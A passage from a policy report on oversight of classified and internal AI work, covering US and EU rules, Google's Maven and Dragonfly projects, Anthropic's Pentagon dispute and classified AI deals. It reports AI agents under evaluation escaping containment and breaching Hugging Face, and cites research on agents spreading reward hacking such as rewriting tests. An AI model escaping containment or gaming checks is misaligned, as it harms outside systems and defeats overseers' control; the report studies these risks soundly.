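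The directive only determines which systems need the extra review, as Lawfare explains. Many people, including some in the Pentagon, mistakenly think it bans certain weapons. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for it in 2023, told reporters that it did not cover science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense. A laboratory can therefore partly develop an autonomous weapon before senior officials have to review it, and by then people may have put a lot of money and enthusiasm into getting it approved.

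Software that finds and ranks targets may not count as a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the whole chain of software from sensor to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Current definitions can put a system in the less supervised category because a person fires the missile, even if a program chose the target and the person had only seconds to object.

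NSPM-11 required the directive to be updated by 3 September and reviewed every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for revising the definitions and leaving the rest of the structure alone. It is unclear whether a new version has replaced the 2023 text.

### Rules that reach classified AI

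Congress has closed one gap with Section 6603 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which covers publicly available AI models that intelligence agencies run on classified networks. According to the text in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, the Director of National Intelligence must apply the intelligence agencies' AI policies to these models "to the greatest extent possible". The agencies' chief AI officer, or another official the Director names, must set testing standards in proportion to risk, including standards for safety, accuracy and lawfulness. The chief AI officer also sets standards for secure computing environments where agencies can test a model before buying it.

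The section prevents an agency from treating a commercial chatbot as ordinary office software just because the public can use it too. But the phrase "to the greatest extent possible" allows exceptions, and the section applies only to the intelligence community, including Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA. A combat command that installs the same chatbot on a classified network has to rely on the Pentagon's own guidance.

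A March notice from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026) prohibits staff at every agency from entering classified or sensitive unclassified information into AI systems connected to the internet or to any environment without the right accreditation. The notice restricts only where data may go, so an agency can comply fully while using a model on an accredited network that gives false answers.

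### A new name for the overseer

On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office. In September the President had ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term covers the same technologies, and rules on security, privacy and responsible use are unchanged, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Existing programmes and contracts continue, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

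The renaming therefore exempts nobody. The office's position is a bigger concern. It both promotes AI across the department and oversees its responsible use, and since August 2025 its head has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the Deputy Secretary. The Pentagon's announcement, reprinted by Soldier Systems (2026), describes the office's job as getting these tools to troops "at speed and scale" and doesn't mention oversight. The *Columbia* board criticised a similar combination of duties at NASA.

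### Review criteria that the public cannot read

The federal framework for reviewing powerful AI models before release is a check on companies, but the administration does not plan to publish it. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to the voluntary framework at the White House on 4 August, two months after an executive order called for one.

Most of what is known about Washington's unpublished AI framework comes from people who were briefed on it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, though one person familiar with the briefing said that nobody had clearly defined either condition. A developer can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release for review by a mixed group of officials. Open-weight models,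 which anyone can download and run, appear to be left out, which would exempt the strongest Chinese models.

The administration has some reason for secrecy, since publishing a list of dangerous cyber abilities and their thresholds might help an attacker, or a company that wanted to stay just below them. That doesn't justify hiding who conducts the review, what a company must do if its model fails, or how many models have gone through it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy nonprofit, objected that a rulebook known only to the companies cannot protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, called it a "de facto licensing regime". Lawmakers also criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). Some want to move the work to a civilian agency.

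In July 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to let the defense secretary exempt "controlled unclassified information" from public-access laws, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*. The label covers sensitive material that does not meet the standard for classification. The department already protects such material, but the label alone is not currently a legal reason to refuse a Freedom of Information Act request. Test results and contract documents for an unclassified AI programme could carry the label. If Congress agreed, a programme could stay unclassified, without the controls that come with special access, and still withhold those records from journalists.

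### Europe's exclusions and the way back

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor does the work. The Act's preamble justifies this on the grounds that international law is a better framework for regulating lethal force and that national security is the responsibility of each member state. Defence ministries, national courts and parliaments oversee these systems, and how well they do so varies by country.

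The exclusion depends on the word "exclusively", and the preamble works through what happens when a system has more than one use:

- Suppose an army's program for spotting people in drone footage goes to the border police, or to a rescue service for a week after a flood. The Act then applies, even though the new use is temporary, and the organisation that puts the program to the new use must make sure it complies.
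- If a company sells the program to armies and police forces from the start, it falls under the Act at once and the company must make it comply. The armies' own use stays outside.
- If an army takes over a civilian program, with or without changes, its military use falls outside the Act.

This rule deals more directly than any other described here with tools that leave an exempted programme. An office in Europe that borrows a military system is not covered by the military's exemption, whereas American officers in Afghanistan reasoned that techniques approved for Guantánamo must be lawful for them too. The rule may be hard to apply. To show compliance, a police force needs to know how the system was trained and tested, and the military may have classified those records. Border and police systems that count as high-risk will be listed in a non-public part of the EU's register, open to regulators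 but not to journalists. The duties for high-risk systems have also not yet taken effect.

The Act does not cover systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also does not cover research, testing and development before a product goes on the market or into service, except for trials in real-world conditions. This second exclusion ends once the developer sells the system or starts using it for its intended purpose. Other EU law, such as data protection, still applies to excluded work.

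### Companies that use their own models

A company can use a model for months before selling it, and outsiders can be harmed during that time. Nolan reports that OpenAI researchers traced a breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, back to early May 2026, when autonomous agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving each other notes in an internal software repository.

No federal statute requires a company to test a model, or tell anyone about it, before its own staff start using it. The August framework may help a little, since staff access to a submitted model is reportedly limited during the 30-day review, and the government logs who uses it. But companies were told to submit models as close to launch as possible, so most internal use would come before the review.

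The EU's AI Act also leaves room for some internal models to escape its rules. It covers companies that build AI systems for their own use, so a firm that ranked job applicants with its own program would have to follow the rules for such programs. The separate duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, begin when a company places the model on the market. According to the preamble, those duties should not apply to a company's own model if it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A laboratory that uses an unreleased model to write research code could rely on this, but its case would be weaker if the model also helped run a product the laboratory sells.

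California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, directly addresses companies' internal use of their AI models. Its heaviest duties fall on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework that explains how the company manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

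The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these internal risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are confidential. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report serious dangers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 requires a company to describe internal deployment, which it could otherwise keep entirely to itself. The law does not require an outsider to test the model or approve its use. The state receives a summary of the company's own assessment, so a company that assesses little will have little to send. The company must publish the law's detailed report on a new model only when outsiders get access to it.

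California's law also does not count risks from lawful federal activity as catastrophic risks, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A model that a company trains or runs for the Pentagon under a classified agreement could therefore fall outside OMB's rules and partly outside California's.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments have brought it close to California's law, so its effect on internal use should be similar. It allows 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days, and it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to receive the reports.

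| Rule | Who is exempt | What replaces it | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB's rules for agencies' AI | AI in national security systems; intelligence agencies, from the minimum practices | Pentagon and intelligence guidance, plus a policy and classified annex ordered in June 2026 | Inspectors general, congressional auditors and committees, if they have access |
| Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons | Early research, less autonomous weapons and urgent cases with a waiver | Legal review and ordinary weapons testing | Pentagon lawyers and a much smaller testing office |
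| Section 6603 on public models in classified settings | Agencies outside the intelligence community | The Pentagon's guidance, for military users | The intelligence agencies' AI officers and the intelligence committees |
| Federal review of frontier models | Companies that decline and, apparently, open-weight models | Company policy and state law | Selected officials, using criteria the public cannot read |
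| EU AI Act, military and security uses | Systems with exclusively military, defence or national security purposes | International and national law | Defence ministries, national courts and parliaments |
| EU AI Act, research and internal use | Research before release; some models for purely internal use | Other EU law and company policy | Data protection authorities, for personal data |
| California's SB 53 | Smaller developers, from most duties; work where a federal contract conflicts | Company policy or the contract | The Office of Emergency Services, from summaries, and the attorney general |
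| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Smaller developers, from most duties | Company policy | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

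## Have the companies and agencies that host secret AI work changed?

The law largely leaves AI companies to enforce their own rules on the models they use internally or supply for classified work. Google has the longest public record of how such rules work in practice, because journalists exposed two of its secret projects in 2018 and it signed a classified contract in 2026.

### Google and Project Maven

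In September 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to use AI to recognise objects in drone footage. The Pentagon had awarded the contract to another company, ECS Federal, and its terms barred either side from issuing a press release without the other's consent. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes sales staff who expected the work to bring in $15 million over the first 18 months and eventually $250 million a year. When the news broke in March 2018, the head of Google's cloud business told employees that the contract was worth "only" $9 million.

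Google hid this work but does not seem to have exempted it from any rule, since it had not yet published a policy on military AI. Its managers disagreed about the secrecy. A senior scientist warned that the story would be "red meat to the media", while Aileen Black, who led government sales, expected a leak and suggested announcing the deal on Google's own terms. In another email, reported by The Intercept (2019), Black wrote of the need to "keep Google under the radar". The Pentagon later withheld all 5,000 pages of its documents on Google's role in Maven, saying they contained security information about critical infrastructure.

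Roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against the contract, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June 2018 Google said it would let the contract expire the following March. It then published AI principles in which it promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It said it would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

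Google's new principles covered the whole company, so Maven fits the pattern in which exposure makes the host stricter. Secrecy delayed the argument by about six months, and staff pressure then forced the change. Google also set up several review programmes, according to The Intercept (2019), though one of the ethics reviews approved the vendor that replaced Google on Maven.

Google may have tightened its control over staff as well. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a former employee who resigned over Maven. She said that Google learned from the protest to shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise. She is only one witness, and Google may have had other reasons. If she is right, Google had a stricter rule on weapons after the scandal, but its employees had fewer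 ways to find out if the company broke it.

### Dragonfly

At the same time, Google was running another secret project, Dragonfly, a search engine for China that would block results on subjects such as human rights and peaceful protest. It is a well-documented case of a secret project at an AI company whose managers tried to bypass the company's own reviewers, though it was not primarily an AI programme.

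New Google products normally have to pass legal, privacy and security reviews. In January 2017 Yonatan Zunger, an engineer with 14 years at the company, took on the privacy review of Dragonfly. According to The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018), Scott Beaumont, the head of Google's China operations, wanted the review to be a formality. Zunger recalled that when Beaumont heard what the reviewers planned to examine, he replied, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions."

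Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees knew about the plan. Managers kept the project's teams apart and told some staff they could lose their jobs if they discussed it with outsiders. Two sources said that leaders often avoided written notes at high-level meetings, as the CIA's managers had with MKULTRA. Zunger's team wrote a report warning that Google would have to operate as part of China's surveillance system. Nobody told him or the security team about a June 2017 meeting where senior leaders discussed the project.

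The Intercept revealed Dragonfly, Google's secret search engine project for China, in August 2018. Google's privacy team learned from The Intercept's reporting that engineers had been using real search queries to work out which sites the search engine should block. The queries came from 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google owned, and company procedure required the privacy team to review such use. The team confronted the managers, Google stopped the engineers from using the data, and work on Dragonfly more or less ended, according to The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018).

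Secrecy made this lapse possible, but there is no sign that it spread beyond the project. Zunger called Beaumont's attitude "quite outside the Google norm", and the privacy team still had the authority to enforce the ordinary rule once it knew about the data. Maven cannot have been the cause, since Dragonfly's engineers started work months before Google won the drone contract. A more likely link between the two projects is that Google's leaders wanted to enter new markets and expected staff to object. The account of the blocked review relies on four people who worked on Dragonfly, three of them anonymous, and Google declined to answer questions about it.

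### The end of the weapons pledge

In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its principles. Google's *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the revision, cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead it, but did not mention the promise. Daily Sabah's *Google removes vows not to use AI for weapons, surveillance* (2025) noted that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier. Google had held a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract since 2022, and dropping the promise made it easier to win more military work.

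Secrecy is the weakest explanation for why Google revised its principles. Google published the new principles and signed its classified AI agreement 14 months later, so the agreement cannot have caused the revision, though the hope of such contracts might have. Competition and a decision by Google's leaders are better explanations, but they are hard to separate because the leaders gave competition as their reason.

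Google kept one consideration from 2018, whether a customer wanted general-purpose technology or something built for the job. This may explain two decisions that otherwise look inconsistent. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for drone swarms. It blamed a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg showed the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. In April it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Ethics review could apparently still stop a weapons project, but it did not stop Google from supplying a general model that the Pentagon might use to choose targets.

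More than 580 employees had signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse the April agreement. The total later reached about 1,000, far fewer than in 2018, and management did not change its mind. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini, told Nolan that many staff did not know about the deal because the company had never clearly announced it. This secrecy probably weakened the opposition, as did layoffs across the industry. Google could also point to rivals that had already signed. In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), the company said it was proud to be part of "a broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies serving national security.

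### Anthropic's looser rules for classified customers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took on classified work before Google did. Its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the company was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers.

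Anthropic in effect exempted these customers from some of the rules it applied to the public. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations, the analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. Commercial Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only a monitor that recorded a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic could not see the scores and had no direct view of what these customers did.

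One incident suggests that the exemption stayed with those customers. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. The stricter safeguards were evidently still working in the ordinary product, even for a government agency with good reasons to ask. Anthropic then helped the agency get the access it needed. This is modest evidence, because it concerns how the product behaved and not whether Anthropic's staff tested or reported less.

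Anthropic never allowed even the Pentagon to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted these limits at first. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it began demanding that Anthropic permit all lawful uses, and Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth's "AI-first" memo required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

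On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until the evening of 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused, arguing that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that surveillance law has not caught up with AI's ability to assemble scattered records into a picture of someone's life. Shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

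### The agreements that followed

OpenAI reached its own classified agreement the same day. *OpenAI Reaches Classified AI Deployment Deal With DOW* (Smith, 2026) reports that the company announced the deal on the Saturday, after the President's order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three "red lines" against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI runs the models in the cloud with its own safety filters and does not install them on devices such as drones. Some of its engineers and safety researchers have security clearances and stay involved.

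The contract still allows "all lawful purposes". It keeps the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons prohibits no particular weapon, so the restriction to the cloud probably does more than this clause to keep OpenAI's models out of such weapons. On 2 March, after public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance, including with personal data bought from commercial brokers. The Pentagon also confirmed that the NSA could not use the service without a new agreement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic". At least one senior employee resigned over it.

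By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, NVIDIA, SpaceX and Reflection. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agreements cover "authorized operational use" on the Pentagon's Secret and more restricted networks. The known terms for three companies differ on who controls the safeguards.

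| | Anthropic, until early 2026 | OpenAI, as amended in March 2026 | Google, from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | A special policy, looser than the commercial one | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
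| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | None where law or policy requires human control | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight |
| Safety filters | A monitor that could not intervene | Run by OpenAI | The government can request changes |
| What the company can see | No direct view of use | Enough, it says, to verify its red lines | Nothing on networks cut off from the internet |

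OpenAI claims its deal has more guardrails than any earlier classified agreement, including Anthropic's. The claim is plausible for technical control, since Anthropic could not watch or block what the Pentagon did with Claude Gov. But Anthropic's two prohibitions were firmer as written. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that Google's terms give the government more freedom than OpenAI's, because Google must remove technical safeguards that obstruct a lawful use. He added that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, and that other clauses might undermine the published ones.

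### Two courts and two statutes

The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, and the company challenged each in a different court. On 27 August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it due process. The judge noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic just after labelling it a danger. She also found that the law at issue covers adversaries who might sabotage a system, and that Anthropic did not fit that definition.

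On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The law behind it also covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority applied this word to Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. The majority also thought the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now label any contractor a risk for enforcing lawful restrictions that officials disliked.

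By then the government had stopped claiming that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after delivery (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026), but the majority relied on the company's control of training and its theoretical ability to send updates. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

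The dispute matters for oversight because a supplier's restrictions are one of the few checks on secret AI work that come from outside the government. The appeals court's ruling makes it riskier for a company to insist on them. The ruling came too late to influence the eight agreements, but the President's order and the designations came early enough to do so. Nolan reports that Google can now argue that refusing the Pentagon's terms would expose it to legal and business risks. It is not known whether Google's leaders signed for that reason. If they did, they were responding to open pressure from a customer, and secrecy had little to do with their decision.

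The Pentagon is replacing Claude on its classified networks. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge, told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the work had moved off Claude and that he expected to finish by the end of the month, according to Vincent. The work already moved included Maven, which the software company Palantir took over after Google's staff forced Google to abandon it. Maven's users now have OpenAI's ChatGPT.

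### Changes outside the classified work

The Pentagon's expectations of its suppliers have plainly changed. In 2025 it accepted a company's limits on surveillance and weapons, and a year later it punished the same company for keeping them. But Hegseth announced the "any lawful use" rule in a memo that applied to both classified and unclassified contracts. Because he imposed the policy on the whole department at once, it is a poor example of a practice spreading from secret programmes.

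There is less evidence from the companies. Google changed its general principles before it signed its classified agreement, and Anthropic's looser terms for the Pentagon do not appear to have weakened the safeguards on its commercial product. OpenAI describes its classified terms in detail but mentions no change for ordinary customers.

Safety staffing is harder to assess. OpenAI promised to involve cleared safety researchers in the classified work, but it did not promise to hire others to cover their other work. If the same people do both jobs, the ordinary models could get less attention, though there is no direct evidence of that.

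Public resignations do not clearly show that secrecy has driven staff to leave. Several safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024, complaining that the company put products ahead of safety, but they left well before the classified agreement. The employees who objected to the military contracts in 2018 and 2026 were mostly protesting about how the military might use the technology. Resignations can still weaken oversight if those who leave are among the people most likely to report problems.

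According to Barkett and colleagues, agents that OpenAI was evaluating used a chain of software flaws to escape containment and compromised Hugging Face's live systems. The breach came a few months after OpenAI signed its classified agreement, which fits spillover from the classified work, but no evidence links the two. A simpler explanation is that the agents had become too capable for OpenAI's containment.

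### Do AI companies show Vaughan's pattern?

In September 2026 Barkett and colleagues argued that AI developers already show four mechanisms that preceded the *Challenger* launch, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX crashes:

- Production pressure: competition between companies, and between the United States and China, leaves the people who urge caution with the burden of proof.
- False assurance from past success: developers treat good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence that the next, more capable model will be safe.
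- Structural secrecy: safety researchers may document a concern that never reaches the people who decide on a release, or that carries no authority when it does.
- Erosion of independent oversight: the companies design, run and enforce the evaluations that are supposed to restrain them, much as Boeing's employees did for the aviation regulator.

The argument is persuasive about the conditions in which AI companies work, but weaker on whether any of them has drifted. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that "consistency is not proof". Resignations and rewritten safety policies could also come from organisations that are learning. To distinguish the two, they suggest checking what prompts each policy revision. A company that is learning should change its policies in response to new safety information, while one that is drifting should loosen them in response to competitors.

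By that test, Google's 2025 revision looks more like drift, since the company cited competition. But the same post announced a tighter version of Google's framework for the risks of its most advanced models, with more attention to model theft and to systems that might deliberately undermine human control. The test would therefore have to be applied to individual rules instead of whole companies.

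Their paper has a more basic limit as evidence about secret programmes. It studies accidents at organisations whose relevant work was largely open, and none of its three cases involved a unit exempted from its host's rules. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that it also treats companies and governments as the same kind of organisation under pressure. If the four mechanisms operate throughout an AI company anyway, standards could slip around a classified programme without the programme being the cause.

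### Training on classified data

Secret AI work could also affect its host in ways that MKULTRA or Lohmann's film company could not, because a model can carry what it learned in one place to another. The Pentagon's plan to train models on classified data is the first example. Models on classified networks could already read secret documents to answer a question, but they did not learn from them. The Decoder reports that, under the plan, a copy of a company's model would train on material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. Officials would first measure how well models performed on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

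It is known only that officials were discussing training AI models on secret data in March 2026, and The Decoder's account relies on a report in MIT Technology Review. The possible effects are inferences. A model trained on several secret programmes might reveal one programme's information to a user cleared only for another, which would defeat compartmentation. Officials could respond by limiting access to very few people, but each restriction would also shrink the group able to test the model, and a company's usual safety staff might be unable to examine a version of their own model.

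Nothing in the plan suggests that a model trained on secrets would return to ordinary use. The Pentagon would have strong reasons to prevent that, since anyone who obtained the model might extract some of the data. Secret work is more likely to influence the companies through cleared engineers, who could return believing that some test is unnecessary, even if they took none of the data with them.

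### Military versions of ordinary models

Companies usually make a specialised model by training an existing one further. The new model shares most of the existing model's code and starts from its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The Pentagon already uses government versions of commercial models. Some went into service in August 2026 on GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work, according to Vincent.

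Military models are normally built from the weights of ordinary ones, so a fault in the ordinary model is likely to appear in the military version. Any effect of military work on ordinary products is inferred. To serve the Pentagon, Google must be able to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Once its engineers have built such a control, other customers can ask for it too, and a later product team might reuse the settings without knowing why they were so loose. This would resemble borrowing a template that lacks a testing step, except that one copied file could affect millions of users.

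Companies can reduce this risk by keeping the versions separate. OpenAI says it does not supply the Pentagon with models that lack safety training or guardrails, which would leave it fewer loosened settings to contain. Anthropic built separate models for national security, and the refusals at the public health agency suggest the separation worked. Neither example shows how a company's code changes over several years, and an outsider would need access to the version history to find out.

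### AI agents that share a workspace

AI agents can also learn bad habits from one another. In November 2026 the researcher Sumer Vaid published *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, which describes 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task through a shortcut that does not achieve the task's purpose, such as rewriting a test so that faulty software passes it.

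Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and agents that had started cheating continued in new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. These effects are far larger than any in the police studies, but counts of complaints against officers are hardly comparable with tests of software agents.

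A network cut off from the rest of the organisation should block this route, so the route seems more likely inside AI companies than between a classified military system and an ordinary office. Companies can also restart an agent without its memory of what the others did, a remedy the Chicago police lacked. That might fail if they train the next model on records of the agents' work, because the new model could then learn the habit.

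## Which safeguards limit the spread, and how well do they work?

An agency cannot wipe an officer's memory of a secret programme as engineers can wipe an AI agent's, so it has to limit what people, documents and tools carry out of the programme and what its reviewers learn to tolerate. Legislators and officials designed most existing safeguards to prevent abuse inside secret programmes. Hardly anyone has measured their effect on the rest of the host institution, so the best guide available is their record inside the programmes.

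### Keeping an exemption within its limits

An exemption can grow to cover work that nobody had in mind when it was granted, as MKULTRA's did inside the CIA. It can also serve as a precedent elsewhere, as Rumsfeld's approval for Guantánamo did in Afghanistan. The easiest defence is to write down what the exemption covers, who may use it and when it ends.

A 2009 executive order that covers all classified work in the United States bans classifying information to conceal lawbreaking. Violations are hard to prove because they depend on the official's motive, and most secret documents also have some plausible security reason behind them. In 2004 the Army classified its first report on Abu Ghraib as Secret, although much of it described crimes by guards. A secrecy researcher complained to the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), and the Pentagon later released most of the report, which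 the press already had. The government does not appear to have punished anyone. J. William Leonard, who ran ISOO at the time, has said he never knew of an official who suffered for classifying too much.

A written charter names the exempt unit, the rule it may skip and the reason. If other managers can read it, they should be less likely to copy the exemption out of envy, since they can see which checks the unit accepted in place of the ordinary ones. But the papers that set up MKULTRA and Rumsfeld's order for Guantánamo both contained written limits, which failed because no one outside the chain of command checked whether they were followed.

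Expiry dates force someone to make the decision again. The 2009 order requires agency heads to review each special access programme (SAP) every year. The best-documented test of regular renewal comes from the National Security Agency's bulk collection of American phone records, another secret programme. From May 2006 a secret court had to renew permission for the collection about every 90 days. The court let analysts search the records only for numbers they had good reason to link to terrorism. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the agency had been checking new records every day against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met that standard. The judge concluded that the privacy rules had never worked effectively. By then the court had renewed the order about ten times, each time relying on the agency's own description of its activities.

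The law behind the programme would also lapse unless Congress renewed it. Congress did so in 2010 and 2011, when many members did not know that the programme existed. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked the court's order to the press, and when the law came up for renewal again in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. An expiry date seems to be a strong safeguard when the people renewing the exemption have independent information about it, and a very weak one otherwise.

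### Reviewers who are allowed to look

Exemptions can also affect the rest of the host institution, because reviewers may stop asking other projects for documents that secret projects never supply. Reviewers with full access have less reason to lower their standards, since the documents exist and they only lacked permission to read them.

Section 119 of Title 10, which Congress passed in 1987, requires the Pentagon to report to the defence committees every year on its SAPs, with descriptions, milestones and costs, and to notify them at least 30 days before starting a new one. The few committee leaders who hear about waived SAPs can seldom get expert help with them. In 2003 a similarly restricted briefing on the National Security Agency's surveillance without warrants made Senator Jay Rockefeller share responsibility for a programme he had almost no means of checking. He wrote to the Vice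 President by hand that he could not evaluate it, partly because he could not consult his staff or a lawyer, and he kept a sealed copy of the letter.

The Pentagon also controls who may talk to the committees. Aftergood (2011), in *Air Force SAP Policy Limits Congressional Contacts*, quotes an Air Force rule from December 2010 that made it "strictly forbidden" to give SAP material to any member of Congress or their staff without approval from the Pentagon's central SAP office. The rule guards against careless briefings that could expose a programme, but it also means that legislators hear mainly what the department has agreed to tell them.

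ISOO has broader access on paper. The executive order says that ISOO's director "shall be afforded access", but an agency head can restrict that access to the director and one employee, or to the director alone for the most sensitive programmes. The Air Force's 2017 policy provided for internal oversight and limited congressional access but left out ISOO. ISOO's director told the Federation of American Scientists that the office would raise the omission with the Air Force. There is no evidence that the Air Force had turned an inspector away, so the omission shows carelessness or reluctance more than refusal. Even with access, one or two people could check whether a programme has the right approvals but could not audit an aircraft programme.

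Inspectors general have larger staffs and can question people inside the host. The CIA's inspectors exposed MKULTRA's covert tests in 1963, when their office still depended entirely on the director. Since 1989 the President has appointed the CIA's inspector general with the Senate's consent. The director can stop an investigation to protect national security but must tell the intelligence committees within seven days. The Secretary of Defense has a similar power over the Pentagon's inspector general.

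In 2004 the CIA's inspector general, John Helgerson, reported that interrogators had gone beyond what the Justice Department had approved. That summer the director suspended the harsh techniques, though the agency later resumed some of them with new legal approval. In 2007 a later director, Michael Hayden, ordered a review of Helgerson's office, which then accepted changes to its procedures. Helgerson could discover abuse and interrupt it but could not end it, and the agency he oversaw was able to put pressure on him.

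The Government Accountability Office (GAO) answers to Congress, so a defense secretary cannot discipline it. Its cleared auditors examine many of the Pentagon's secret programmes, but it has much less access to the intelligence agencies. The Justice Department argued in 1988 that GAO had no authority to review intelligence activities. Congress ordered a directive on GAO's access in 2010, but the resulting 2011 rules still generally keep auditors away from core intelligence work. A programme can therefore lose one of its strongest outside reviewers by moving from the Pentagon to the CIA.

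### The A-12 and its cost reviewers

The Navy's A-12 was a stealthy attack aircraft meant to fly from carriers. In January 1988 the Navy hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop it, under a fixed-price contract with a ceiling of about $4.8 billion. The A-12 was a special access programme, so few people could review its costs.

In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney reviewed the Pentagon's main aircraft projects and assured Congress that the A-12 was going well. Five weeks later the contractors told the Navy that they would deliver the aircraft late and exceed the contract's cost ceiling by more than they could absorb. Cheney cancelled the A-12 in January 1991, after the government had spent well over $2 billion.

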